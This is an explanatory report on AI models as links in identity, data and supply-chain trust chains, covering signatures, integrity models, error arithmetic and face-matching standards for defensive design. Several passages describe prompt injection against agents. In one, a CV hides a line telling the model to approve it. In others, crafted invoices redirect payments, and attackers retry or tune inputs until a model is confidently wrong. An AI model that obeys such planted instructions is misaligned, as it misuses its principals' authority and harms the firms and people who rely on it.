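# AI models as links in identity, data and supply-chain trust chains

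## What a trust chain is and how a model becomes part of one

A trust chain is a series of parties, checks or components, called links, in which each relies on an assertion from the previous one. For example, a shop that accepts a card relies on a payment network, which relies on the bank that issued the card, which relies on whoever checked the customer's passport years ago. Most chains have no single owner, and few people who depend on one have seen all of it.

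Until recently, the links in trust chains were people and ordinary programs. A help-desk clerk reset a password, a script deployed a new setting, and an accountant approved an invoice. Language models now do some of this work, usually inside agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions and software carries them out. A tool call is the structured part of the model's output that the software executes, such as a command or a payment request.

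### Three ordinary chains

Take a login. An employee opens her firm's expenses system, and the system sends her to the firm's identity provider, a service that manages everyone's accounts. She types a password and confirms on her phone. This step is authentication: establishing who or what is making a request. The identity provider then issues a token, a digital credential that a program presents to prove its authority. Here the token is a signed message that names her account, the one system that may accept it and an expiry time. The expenses system checks the signature, looks up her role and lets her approve claims up to a limit. That is authorization, deciding whether this requester may do this particular thing. She is the principal, the person whose authority the action uses. (An organisation or a program can be a principal too.)

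Each link asserts little and takes a lot on trust. On an employee's first day, the personnel office asserts that an account belongs to her. When she logs in, the identity provider asserts that somebody with her password and her phone has just passed its check, and it relies on the personnel office for the rest. The expenses system relies on the identity provider for her identity, and asserts to its database that an authorised approver has approved a claim. The database accepts any well-formed request from the expenses system. If she forgets her password, a help-desk clerk can reset it, and every later link then depends on the clerk's judgement of who was calling.

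A signed record carries data instead of a session. The *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) describes a family of standards for such records, and most of those standards became official by May 2025. Suppose a university issues a digital degree certificate. The registrar asserts that the student passed. The university's issuing software accepts the registrar's entry as given and asserts, with the university's signature, that the record contained it. The graduate presents the certificate as her own. The employer's software checks the signature, but takes on trust that the key is the university's and that the registrar made no mistake. Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* describes the cryptography as a check on the "structural validity" of a set of claims. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that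 the verifiability of a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein".

The software case has more links. JavaScript developers download packages from npm, a public registry, and npm's *Generating provenance statements* explains how a package can carry provenance, a record of where it came from and how it was built. The maintainers keep their source code in a repository and assert that it is the code they mean to release. A hosted build service turns the code into a package and issues a token that identifies the build. Sigstore, a signing service, relies on that token to issue a short-lived certificate asserting the build's identity, and records the certificate in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The registry asserts that an authorised account published the package. The developer who downloads it can check all the signatures with one command, but must still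 trust that the maintainers' code is harmless and that the build service ran the build properly. Many packages also lack provenance. In npm's sample output, 1,267 packages have a valid registry signature and 74 have attestations, the signed statements that carry provenance.

### What a signature proves

If the signing key has stayed secret, a valid signature proves that the key's holder signed exactly these bytes (origin) and that nobody has changed them since (integrity). It is not evidence that the content is true or that a decision was right. For example, npm tells developers that provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code, only that they can trace the package to its source code and build instructions and audit those.

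In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package artifacts across 42 packages of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, all with cryptographically valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, the attackers proposed a code change from their own copy of the repository, and a misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the main repository's privileges. That code planted files in a cache, which the official release build later restored. Once inside the release build, the attackers' code read the build's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages. The attestations therefore correctly named the repository, workflow and builder, and a developer who required the expected builder would have accepted the packages. SLSA argues that a build platform with proper isolation between builds would have blocked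 this route. It also concedes that, in general, a platform can record what ran inside it but cannot guarantee that what ran was sound.

Signing a model's output has the same limit. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) built a scheme in which the deployer, the service that hosts an agent, signs a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each output it releases. The agent never holds the key. A recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a registry of known deployers to learn which one released those exact bytes. The scheme added little time in a live test on one machine, where tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with the full evidence and 771 without it. Liu and Yu treat the model itself as untrusted and say explicitly that a signature cannot establish that an output was benign.

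Suppose an invoice carries a fraudster's bank account number and a model copies the number into a payment request. The deployer signs the request. The signature is valid at every later link, but the money goes to the fraudster.

### From output to effect

A wrong sentence on a screen does little until somebody acts on it, but an agent can act without waiting for a person. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that an agent can use its tools to read a database, send mail or move money, so a bad output can result in a harmful action.

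Three effects of a model's output matter most for a trust chain. The output can grant access by resetting a password or adding an account to a group. Outsiders have taken over Instagram accounts this way, and the damage lasts because every later link will treat whoever gained access as the rightful principal. The output can also change a configuration, such as by opening a firewall port or switching off a log, so that later checks run under altered rules. Finally, it can trigger a transaction such as a payment, a refund or an order, which may be hard to reverse once money or goods have moved.

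How far an error spreads depends on what comes between the model's output and its effect. The output is advice when a person reads it and then acts on their own authority. It is a decision when it selects one of the outcomes a developer set in advance, such as approve or refuse, and software carries that outcome out with no person in between. It is an action when it is a tool call that runs directly, in which the model has filled in the command, the payee or the amount.

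| Effect | The output advises | The output decides | The output executes directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting access | The model summarises a recovery request; a clerk resets the password | The model returns "approve"; the recovery program sends a link to the address on file | The model issues the reset and supplies the address |
| Changing a configuration | The model drafts a firewall rule; an engineer reviews and applies it | The model labels a waiting change "low risk"; the pipeline deploys it | The model writes the rule and runs the command that installs it |
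| Triggering a transaction | The model notes that an invoice matches an order; an accountant pays | The model returns "match"; the system pays the supplier on record | The model writes the payment request, account number included |

The role of a model's output can change without any change to the model. A recruiter who reads each CV alongside the model's score is using the score as advice. If the firm then sets its software to reject everyone who scores below 60, the score becomes a decision. A clerk who approves two hundred recommendations an hour with little scrutiny is only nominally taking advice, so for the purpose of judging the chain, that output also counts as a decision.

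An attacker who can influence a model's decision can turn a refusal into an approval. The risk is greater when the model's output is executed directly, because the attacker may be able to choose the payee. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to gauge this risk by assuming the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. An enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules, can limit the damage in that worst case.

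### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew of programs that misused their authority on an outsider's behalf long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics about its own use in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing file in the same directory. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it write to the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

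Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds none good enough. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write only to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. Hardy says the problem is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user can pass the compiler a capability for his own file but not for the billing file, because he doesn't have one for it.

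A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An agent that answers customers' mail fits this pattern closely because the firm gives it authority and strangers write much of the text it reads. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate input, but a model receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's message in one run of text.

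Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model does not enforce a boundary between instructions to follow and data to process.

David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that designers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion, as existing defences do. This is a stronger claim than Hardy's view that the right architecture would eliminate the problem.

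The login chain does not show where the content that prompted a request came from. Records of who acts on whose behalf, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls identity binding, establish whose authority a request may draw on. They would not have helped in Hardy's case, because the compiler did have its licence. A second survey, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), therefore separates a map of delegated authority from a map of where content came from. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the system consults both to check what authority is available and whether the content that prompted the action is allowed to prompt it.

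### Integrity models and the missing certificate

Kenneth Biba set out rules for which content may influence which in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. Military computer security was then mostly about secrecy, but Biba was concerned with sabotage. He assigned every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which for data reflects how much damage an improper change could do. Young notes in *Modeling Integrity* that by "the Biba model" people usually mean the strict integrity policy, under which a program may read only data at its own level or above and modify only data at its own level or below.

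Let I(x) be the integrity level of x, and suppose information passes from data a through a program p into data b. The program read a, so I(p) ≤ I(a). It modified b, so I(b) ≤ I(p). Therefore I(b) ≤ I(a). Repeating the step extends this result to chains of any length, so low-integrity data cannot reach high-integrity data through intermediaries, provided that somebody assigned the levels correctly.

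The same report describes a more permissive low-water-mark policy. A program may read anything, but its integrity level then becomes the lower of its own and the data's, min(I(p), I(a)). Narisetty and colleagues apply this to agents, so that a model that has read an untrusted web page drops to the page's level and may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. David C relays a version, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the rule to an agent's memory, so that a note derived from several sources gets the lowest authority among them. MITRE conceded in 1977 that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lose access to files it needs and regain it only by starting again.

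The report's third policy, the ring policy, lets a program read anything and keep its level. The program must then validate whatever it reads, and someone must verify that it does. An agent that browses the web and keeps its right to pay invoices is in effect running under the ring policy, but without anyone verifying that it validates what it reads.

Businesses cannot simply adopt strict integrity, because every invoice comes from outside. In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, proposed a model that addresses this problem. Trusted records such as a ledger may change only through certified procedures, and whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it. For every possible value of an unverified input, a procedure must either make a valid change or make none. A conventional invoice program can plausibly meet this condition,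 since it looks up the supplier in an approved list, finds the matching order, adds up the lines, and either posts the entry or rejects it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) names both Biba and Clark–Wilson as ancestors of its rules for agents.

If a model replaces the invoice program, it reads a PDF from a stranger and produces a ledger entry that the later links treat as a trusted record. The model is then doing the work of a certified procedure. Typically nobody has certified it, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the condition covers every possible PDF, including those an attacker wrote to steer the model. A high score on a thousand test invoices is evidence about similar invoices, but an attacker can send a different kind. It is more realistic to certify a small fixed check placed after the model, or a rule like the one in *PerMIT* (2026), under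 which untrusted content may not drive a sensitive action unless the user has authorised the exact value involved.

Without such a check, uncertainty about the model's output passes to the rest of the chain. Some of it comes from the model itself, which can misread a genuine invoice. Some comes from the inputs, which may be false, out of date or malicious even when the model reads them correctly. The rest comes from the host, the company that runs the model. The host can update the model, replace it or stop serving it, and the customer often can't tell what changed. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), points out that organisations that build on an external model have to cope with opaque behaviour and dependence on the provider. In its survey, 78% of respondents reported limited or partial visibility of their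 organisation's AI supply chain, but the sample of 18 respondents from 13 organisations is too small to generalise from.

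## Mapping a chain and estimating how reliable it is

Estimating how much error a chain passes on requires writing the chain down first. For example, a wholesaler might use an agent to pay suppliers. Every hour the agent opens the accounts mailbox, extracts the text of each attached invoice and sends it, with the firm's instructions, to a hosted model. The request goes through a router, a service that forwards requests to model providers and can read them. The model's reply returns through the same router and contains a tool call with an account number, an amount and a reference. Payment software then sends the payment instruction to the bank.

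### Drawing the map

The mapping starts from effects and works backwards. The first step is to list every model output that makes something happen outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* defines this category broadly enough to include reading data, so a database lookup belongs on the list along with a payment. The wholesaler's agent makes payments, files each email as handled, replies to suppliers and updates the supplier record when an invoice contains new bank details. Staff would probably name the payments first. The record update is easy to overlook and may be the worst effect, because one false entry redirects every later payment to that supplier.

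The second step is to trace the authority behind each effect back to a person who was entitled to grant it. The bank accepts the payment because the payment software holds the firm's credential. The payment software accepts the request because an administrator gave the agent an account with a £10,000 limit. The administrator acted for the finance director, who signed the bank mandate. For the supplier record, there may be no such person, because the permission to edit records may have come with the account without anyone deciding that the agent should have it.

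The third step is to trace the content of each value in the tool call separately. The account number came from the model's reply to a prompt, and the prompt contained text from a PDF that somebody emailed. The router carried both the prompt and the reply. The developer's instructions and the provider's training also shaped the reply. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) proposes a taxonomy that can help with this part of the inventory. It covers the data sources, models, agents and services behind an AI system's output, and is meant for people without much AI expertise.

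The two traces only partly overlap. The router is not in the authority trace, because nobody gave it authority over the firm's money, but it could change the account number in transit. The mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers supply its contents.

| Link | What the next link takes on trust | Trace | Who can repair a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sender | The account belongs to the supplier | Content | The supplier, if the sender is genuine |
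| Mailbox and text extraction | The text matches the attachment | Both | The firm |
| Router | Request and reply arrived unaltered | Content | The router's operator |
| Hosted model | The tool call reflects the invoice and the firm's instructions | Content | The model provider |
| Agent software | The request is within the agent's authority | Both | The firm |
| Payment software | The firm authorised this payment | Both | The firm |

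The last column matters because a firm can't fix everything it depends on. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much control one organisation has. The organisation may govern every agent, share agreed rules with other organisations, or operate in the open with no common authority. The wholesaler can repair its own text extraction, but can only complain, switch or check the results if the router goes wrong.

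The two written traces show where a value can pass from an outsider to an effect without a fixed check, as the account number does here. The firm could change the payment software to take only a supplier's name from the model and look up the account itself. A bad invoice, router or model could then still cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to anyone outside the supplier records, provided that the agent cannot edit those records.

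Maps go out of date quickly. *Authorization Architectures* describes how an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any new code, and recommends fresh approval whenever an agent's tools change. It also warns of unregistered "shadow agents", which may appear to other systems only as a generic key. It proposes an inventory that records, for each agent, the tools it can call, the data that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create and the principal responsible for it.

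### Links in series

Let p₁ be the probability that the first link does its job on a given invoice, p₂ the same for the second, and so on. If the links fail independently and any failure spoils the payment, the probability that all n links work is

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Six links at 99% each give 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Twenty give about 82%. For a wholesaler with the six links above and 500 invoices a month, 94% means about 29 spoiled payments. To bring the whole chain up to 99%, each of the six would have to reach about 99.83%. (The same product gives the uptime of services that must all be running, a separate matter from whether their results are right.)

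Real links don't fail independently, but the probability that at least one fails is still no greater than the sum of their separate failure probabilities (the union bound). If each link fails 1% of the time, that limit is 6% for six links and 20% for twenty. The chain also fails at least as often as its worst link, so a six-link chain fails between 1% and 6% of the time. Assuming independence gives 5.9%, close to the top of that range. When link failures coincide, fewer payments fail overall, because a payment that fails at several links is still only one failed payment.

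The product leaves out recovery, so the estimate is too low when a later link catches an error, as when a bank rejects an account number that the model garbled. It also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Reid and colleagues point out that in long plans an early error compounds over every later step. One misread instruction could therefore spoil a whole batch of payments.

The 99% figure is a bigger weakness. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations, and found that the share of notes flagged went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A vendor's accuracy figure for invoices means little until the vendor says what it counts as an error. Small tests can also mislead, because if the true error rate were 1%, a trial of 300 invoices would still find no errors about one time in twenty. A single pass over the test set can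 hide inconsistency, which is why Reid and colleagues distinguish being able to succeed from succeeding consistently across repeated trials.

### Attackers who can try again

Suppose a crafted invoice has a 1% chance of producing a fraudulent payment. An attacker who sends n of them, each with an independent chance q of success, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 1% and 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the firm blocks a sender after five failures, the chance drops to about 5%, but only if the firm can tell that the attempts come from the same attacker. The formula again simplifies by assuming that attempts are independent. Resending an identical file to a model that always gives the same answer doesn't improve the attacker's chances, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

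The firm can't estimate q from its ordinary error rate, because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the model misreads 1% of ordinary invoices, and all the misread invoices print two account numbers close together. An attacker who discovers this will use that layout every time, so the error rate on the attacker's invoices could be near 100%. Deliberate attack tests give a better estimate of q, but only for the attacks the testers thought of.

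### Screening when attacks are rare

Many firms put a filter in front of the payment step. Suppose one such firm screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The filter misses 5% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

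Five malicious requests get through. Of the 1,094 blocked requests, only 95 are malicious, which is under 9%. Because the rest come from honest suppliers, a clerk who reviews the blocked requests may well start releasing payments out of habit.

This happens because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detected frauds. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the malicious share of blocked requests to about 49%. Halving the misses would stop two or three more frauds but leave the clerk with almost the same number of blocked requests. Which improvement is worth more depends on the costs of fraud and of delaying a supplier, which the table doesn't include.

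The filter still reduces the malicious share of requests that get through from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. But the figure of 100 malicious requests is usually a guess, since a firm only knows about the frauds it has discovered. The 5% miss rate also applies to each attempt, so an attacker who can resubmit has a better than even chance of getting past the filter within 14 tries, if the attempts are independent.

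### Adding a second reviewer

A natural way to reduce missed frauds is to have a second model check the first. The probability that both miss a fraud is the probability that the first misses it, multiplied by the probability that the second misses a fraud the first has missed. If each model misses 10% of frauds and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If their errors are correlated, so that the second misses 60% of the frauds the first missed, together they miss 6%.

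Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint miss rate in terms of the two error rates and the correlation ρ between the errors:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are error rates. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the 6% case implies a correlation of about 0.56. If ρ is unknown, the joint rate can be as high as the better reviewer's error rate. Reviewers with error rates of 10% and 5% would jointly miss 0.5% if their errors were independent and 5% at worst.

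*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how correlated models' errors are, using three datasets: the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and the ratings that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face data, the figures were 42% and 13%. On both leaderboards, models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. Two models from Google and Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between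 them. Brand names may therefore be a poor guide to whether two models are really different.

The Helm figure matches the 60% in the fraud calculation only by coincidence. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the joint miss rate depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first is. Both quantities matter if the wholesaler pays whenever two models extract the same account number. If both are wrong on 6% of invoices and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, 3.6% of invoices will pass the comparison with a wrong number.

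Newer measurements point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge, among other tasks, whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. To express how much independent evidence k judges supply, Kohli uses

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between pairs of judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time; independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on that dataset and beat it on two others.

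Even after Kohli made a fine adjustment for item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, between 66% and 87% of the panel's shortfall remained. The adjustment matters because people disagreed about many of these items, so the judges may have shared an arguable answer rather than a mistake. The exact numbers probably won't carry over to invoices, where the right answer is usually clearer.

Buying the second model from another company helps less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged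 from 0.5% to 29%, so a firm would do better to measure pairs on its own invoices than to choose by brand.

Some shared errors come from the input the models receive, not from how the models were built. *FinExam-10K* (2026) includes 188 finance exam questions that all 17 tested models got wrong, and on 41 of them every model chose the same wrong option. But 141 of the 188 questions had incomplete context, and adding a second model can't supply the missing information. Shared images can produce the same pattern. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult medical cases, all seven systems failed 11 of 32 cases, and on one hip X-ray all seven missed the same second fracture. Results on 32 deliberately hard cases are weak evidence about routine work, but difficult cases are where a second opinion is most needed.

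This suggests giving the wholesaler's second reviewer different evidence from the first. Two models that read the same forged PDF can both copy the forged account number accurately. A clerk who calls the supplier on a phone number already on file is much less likely to repeat the error.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that the invoice total is above £5,000 and that it is £5,000 or less. A model that accepts both is wrong about one, so two models that both accept both claims share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers. It cannot detect errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

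### Calibration

Firms often use a model's stated confidence to decide which cases a person sees. That works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases to which the model assigns 90% confidence turn out to be right. The wholesaler can check this by grouping past invoices by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group. If the model assigned 99% confidence to 1,000 invoices and got 950 right, a rule that automatically pays invoices at 99% would let through 50 errors instead of the expected 10. Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common failings of language models. Agreement within a panel can mislead in the same way, as Kohli's unanimous verdicts did.

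Calibration alone isn't enough. In the screening example, a filter that gave every request a 0.1% chance of being malicious would be perfectly calibrated but would catch nothing, because it couldn't tell requests apart. Calibration, like the average error rate, is also specific to a particular mix of cases. When Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out shared errors, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets, which nobody had designed to fool it. A fraudster can deliberately keep adjusting an invoice until the model is confidently wrong and the invoice is paid automatically.

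### Whether trust passes along a chain

Multiplying along a chain assumes that trust in one link carries over to whatever that link depends on. Computer scientists have disputed this since the 1990s. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to any account in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent or even knowledge. Suppose the wholesaler's router starts sending some requests to a cheaper provider. If trust is transitive in this sense, the wholesaler now trusts a company it has never heard of. Christianson and Harbison argue that nobody has to accept this, and that proofs to the contrary typically rest on unpalatable logical assumptions.

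*Transitive Trust*, a Columbia University lecture slide, states the opposite, that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often without knowing it. This is hard to deny as a description of who can hurt the wholesaler.

The two sides are partly using the word "trust" differently. In *Living in an Impossible World*, Christianson (2013) separates trust from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. Trust, in Christianson's sense, involves accepting a risk that the other party will act against one's interests, and Alice can avoid some of that risk by checking the result. A wholesaler that compares every account number with its own records still relies on the router to deliver replies, but no longer has to trust it with the number. The firm's map should therefore trace reliance all the way back and separately mark the links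 whose work the firm cannot check.

Even an honest recommendation may not hold for the person who receives it. In Christianson's example, Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because Carol serviced his car well. Carol did so because she fancies Bob, so Alice gets a worse deal. A large customer's sincere praise for a model provider may likewise be unhelpful to a small customer.

The Columbia slide also equates the security of a network of trust with that of its weakest link. This works when an attacker can choose which link to attack. It is too optimistic for accidental failures, because a chain of six independent links, each 99% reliable, is about 94% reliable.

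*Modelling a Public-Key Infrastructure* (Maurer, 1996) describes a model in which trust passes from one party to another only with explicit permission. People use public keys to check signatures, and certificates are signed statements of who owns which key. Level 1 trust in someone means accepting the certificates they issue. Level 2 means also accepting their recommendations of other issuers, and higher levels continue the pattern. Alice can therefore accept Bob's certificates without accepting everyone he recommends.

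Maurer then attaches a probability to each statement. If Alice is 90% confident that she has X's real key, 70% confident in X as an issuer and 80% confident in X's certificate for Bob, her confidence in Bob's key is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. If a second, independent path through Y gives 0.612, the probability that at least one path holds is 0.504 + 0.612 − (0.504 × 0.612), or about 0.81. But if both paths lead to the same intermediary Z, whom Alice trusts at 0.7 and whose certificate for Bob she rates at 0.95, the result falls to about 0.54. Two hosted models behind one router have the same weakness because both depend on that router.

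The model accounts for shared links of this kind automatically, but hidden connections, such as two issuers belonging to one organisation, are harder to include. Maurer notes that a full description of such dependencies grows exponentially with the number of parties. Users must also supply precise probabilities, which Maurer calls a drawback.

Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, addresses that drawback by measuring ignorance separately. An opinion about a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, plus a default probability a, used where evidence is lacking. The expected probability is b + ua. With r favourable and s unfavourable observations, b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2). A router with no track record has u = 1, while one that has failed half of a thousand checks has b and d of almost a half each. If a is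 one half, both routers have an expected probability of 50%, but the firm knows far more about the second.

When A hears about a statement only through B, Jøsang discounts B's opinion by A's opinion of B. Write b, d and u for A's opinion of B as an adviser, and b′, d′ and u′ for B's opinion of the statement. A's resulting opinion is

belief = b × b′
disbelief = b × d′
uncertainty = d + u + b × u′.

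In Jøsang's courtroom example, a judge has belief 0.9 in a witness, who has belief 0.9 in a claim. The judge's belief in the claim is then 0.81, with uncertainty 0.19. As a chain gets longer, belief keeps shrinking, and the lost belief becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief. The formula assumes independent opinions, so the same party may not appear twice in a chain. The wholesaler's router handles both the request and the reply, so it must be counted only once.

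The discounting rule also treats a distrusted adviser as uninformative. If the wholesaler completely distrusts the router, the formula returns total uncertainty about the account number. With a default probability of one half, that becomes a 50% chance that the number is right. If the router's operator is stealing payments, the true chance may be close to zero.

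## Letting a model decide who gets access

Models now compare faces, help people regain access to locked accounts, and write or apply the rules on who may do what. This section starts with face matching because its errors have agreed definitions and numerical limits, which the other two tasks mostly lack.

### Recognising a face

A face matcher turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. When someone opens a bank account online, the software makes one template from the passport photograph and another from a selfie, then computes a similarity score. Lighting, age and camera angle affect the score, so it varies even when both photographs show the same person. Somebody must choose a threshold t, and the software accepts any pair that scores t or more.

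Two error rates follow from that choice:

false match rate = P(score ≥ t, given two different people)
false non-match rate = P(score < t, given the same person twice).

Raising the threshold t reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Only a better matcher or better pictures can reduce both. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that operators usually favour a low false match rate, because a genuine user the system rejects can try again or log in another way.

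That document is part of SP 800-63-4, the current US federal standard for digital identity. Its companion volume on opening accounts, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), sets slightly different limits.

| | Opening an account | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group |
| False non-match rate | At most 1 in 100 | Under 5% (recommended) |
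| Gap between groups | No group more than 25% worse than the whole population | No separate rule |
| Spoofs accepted | Under 7% | Under 7% (recommended) |

The false match limit used to be ten times looser, at 1 in 1,000, and Biometric Update attributes the change partly to better technology.

The rules on groups exist because a matcher that meets the limit overall may still confuse members of one group more often than members of others. The same threshold has to serve everybody, since NIST considers it infeasible to set a different one for each group. Under the 25% rule, if 0.6% of genuine applicants fail overall, no group's failure rate may exceed 0.75%. Operators must also test under conditions close to real use and publish the results. A buyer can therefore ask for the figures by sex, age and skin tone, measured on the kind of phones its own customers have.

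### Searching a database

Those limits apply to one-to-one checks, where the applicant has said who she is and the software makes a single comparison. In a one-to-many search, the software compares one face with every record. At one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a search of a million records produces about 100 false matches:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100.

Someone who has never been in the database would appear to match about 100 people in it, because the matcher makes a million comparisons, each with the same error rate as before.

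For these searches, NIST instead limits the share that wrongly pick out somebody else to 1 in 1,000. For each comparison, this is far stricter than 1 in 10,000. If errors were independent, a search of a million records could meet the limit only with a false match rate of about one in a billion. The share of wrong searches also rises as a database grows, so tests must use a database at least 90% as large as the real or planned one.

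The standard allows such searches to find, for example, applicants who already have an account under another name. Even at the permitted error rate, a service that enrolled a million honest people could wrongly flag 1,000 of them as duplicates. The operator may not turn anyone away until a person has confirmed the match. NIST gives the example of twins who each send in a photograph.

### Spoofs, injected video and forged documents

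The login standard defines its false match rate for impostors who make no effort to resemble the victim. A determined impostor might attempt a presentation attack, such as holding a photograph up to the camera, playing a video on a second screen or wearing a mask. To counter these attacks, liveness-check software looks for signs of a live person, such as depth, skin texture or a response to a prompt.

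A 7% acceptance rate for spoofs is a greater risk when attackers can try repeatedly. With a liveness check in place, NIST lets a login system allow up to 100 consecutive failures before it disables face recognition, with a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts after the tenth. Over 100 attempts, a stranger relying on luck would have about a 1% chance of getting in. An attacker whose spoof works 7% of the time would almost certainly get in if the attempts were independent, but they probably aren't, since a mask that fails once will tend to fail again. NIST also requires a physical authenticator alongside the face, such as a registered phone or a security key, so the attacker would need that too. Operators may set lower limits on attempts. NIST bars voice comparison for logins.

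In an injection attack, the attacker's software replaces the camera's output with a prepared video, often a deepfake. Nothing false is in front of the camera, so a check for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen finds neither. A good deepfake can also blink and turn its head. NIST says liveness checks make injection harder, because the forgery has to pass them too, but cannot stop every injection attack.

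The standard therefore requires services that check identity remotely to look for virtual cameras, device emulators and phones with their built-in protections removed. They must analyse all submitted images and video for signs of manipulation, test their detectors on known forgeries, and tell organisations that rely on the service how many forgeries the detectors missed. In live video interviews, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and her face. NIST also recommends attestation of the capture device. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added injection detection to its criteria.

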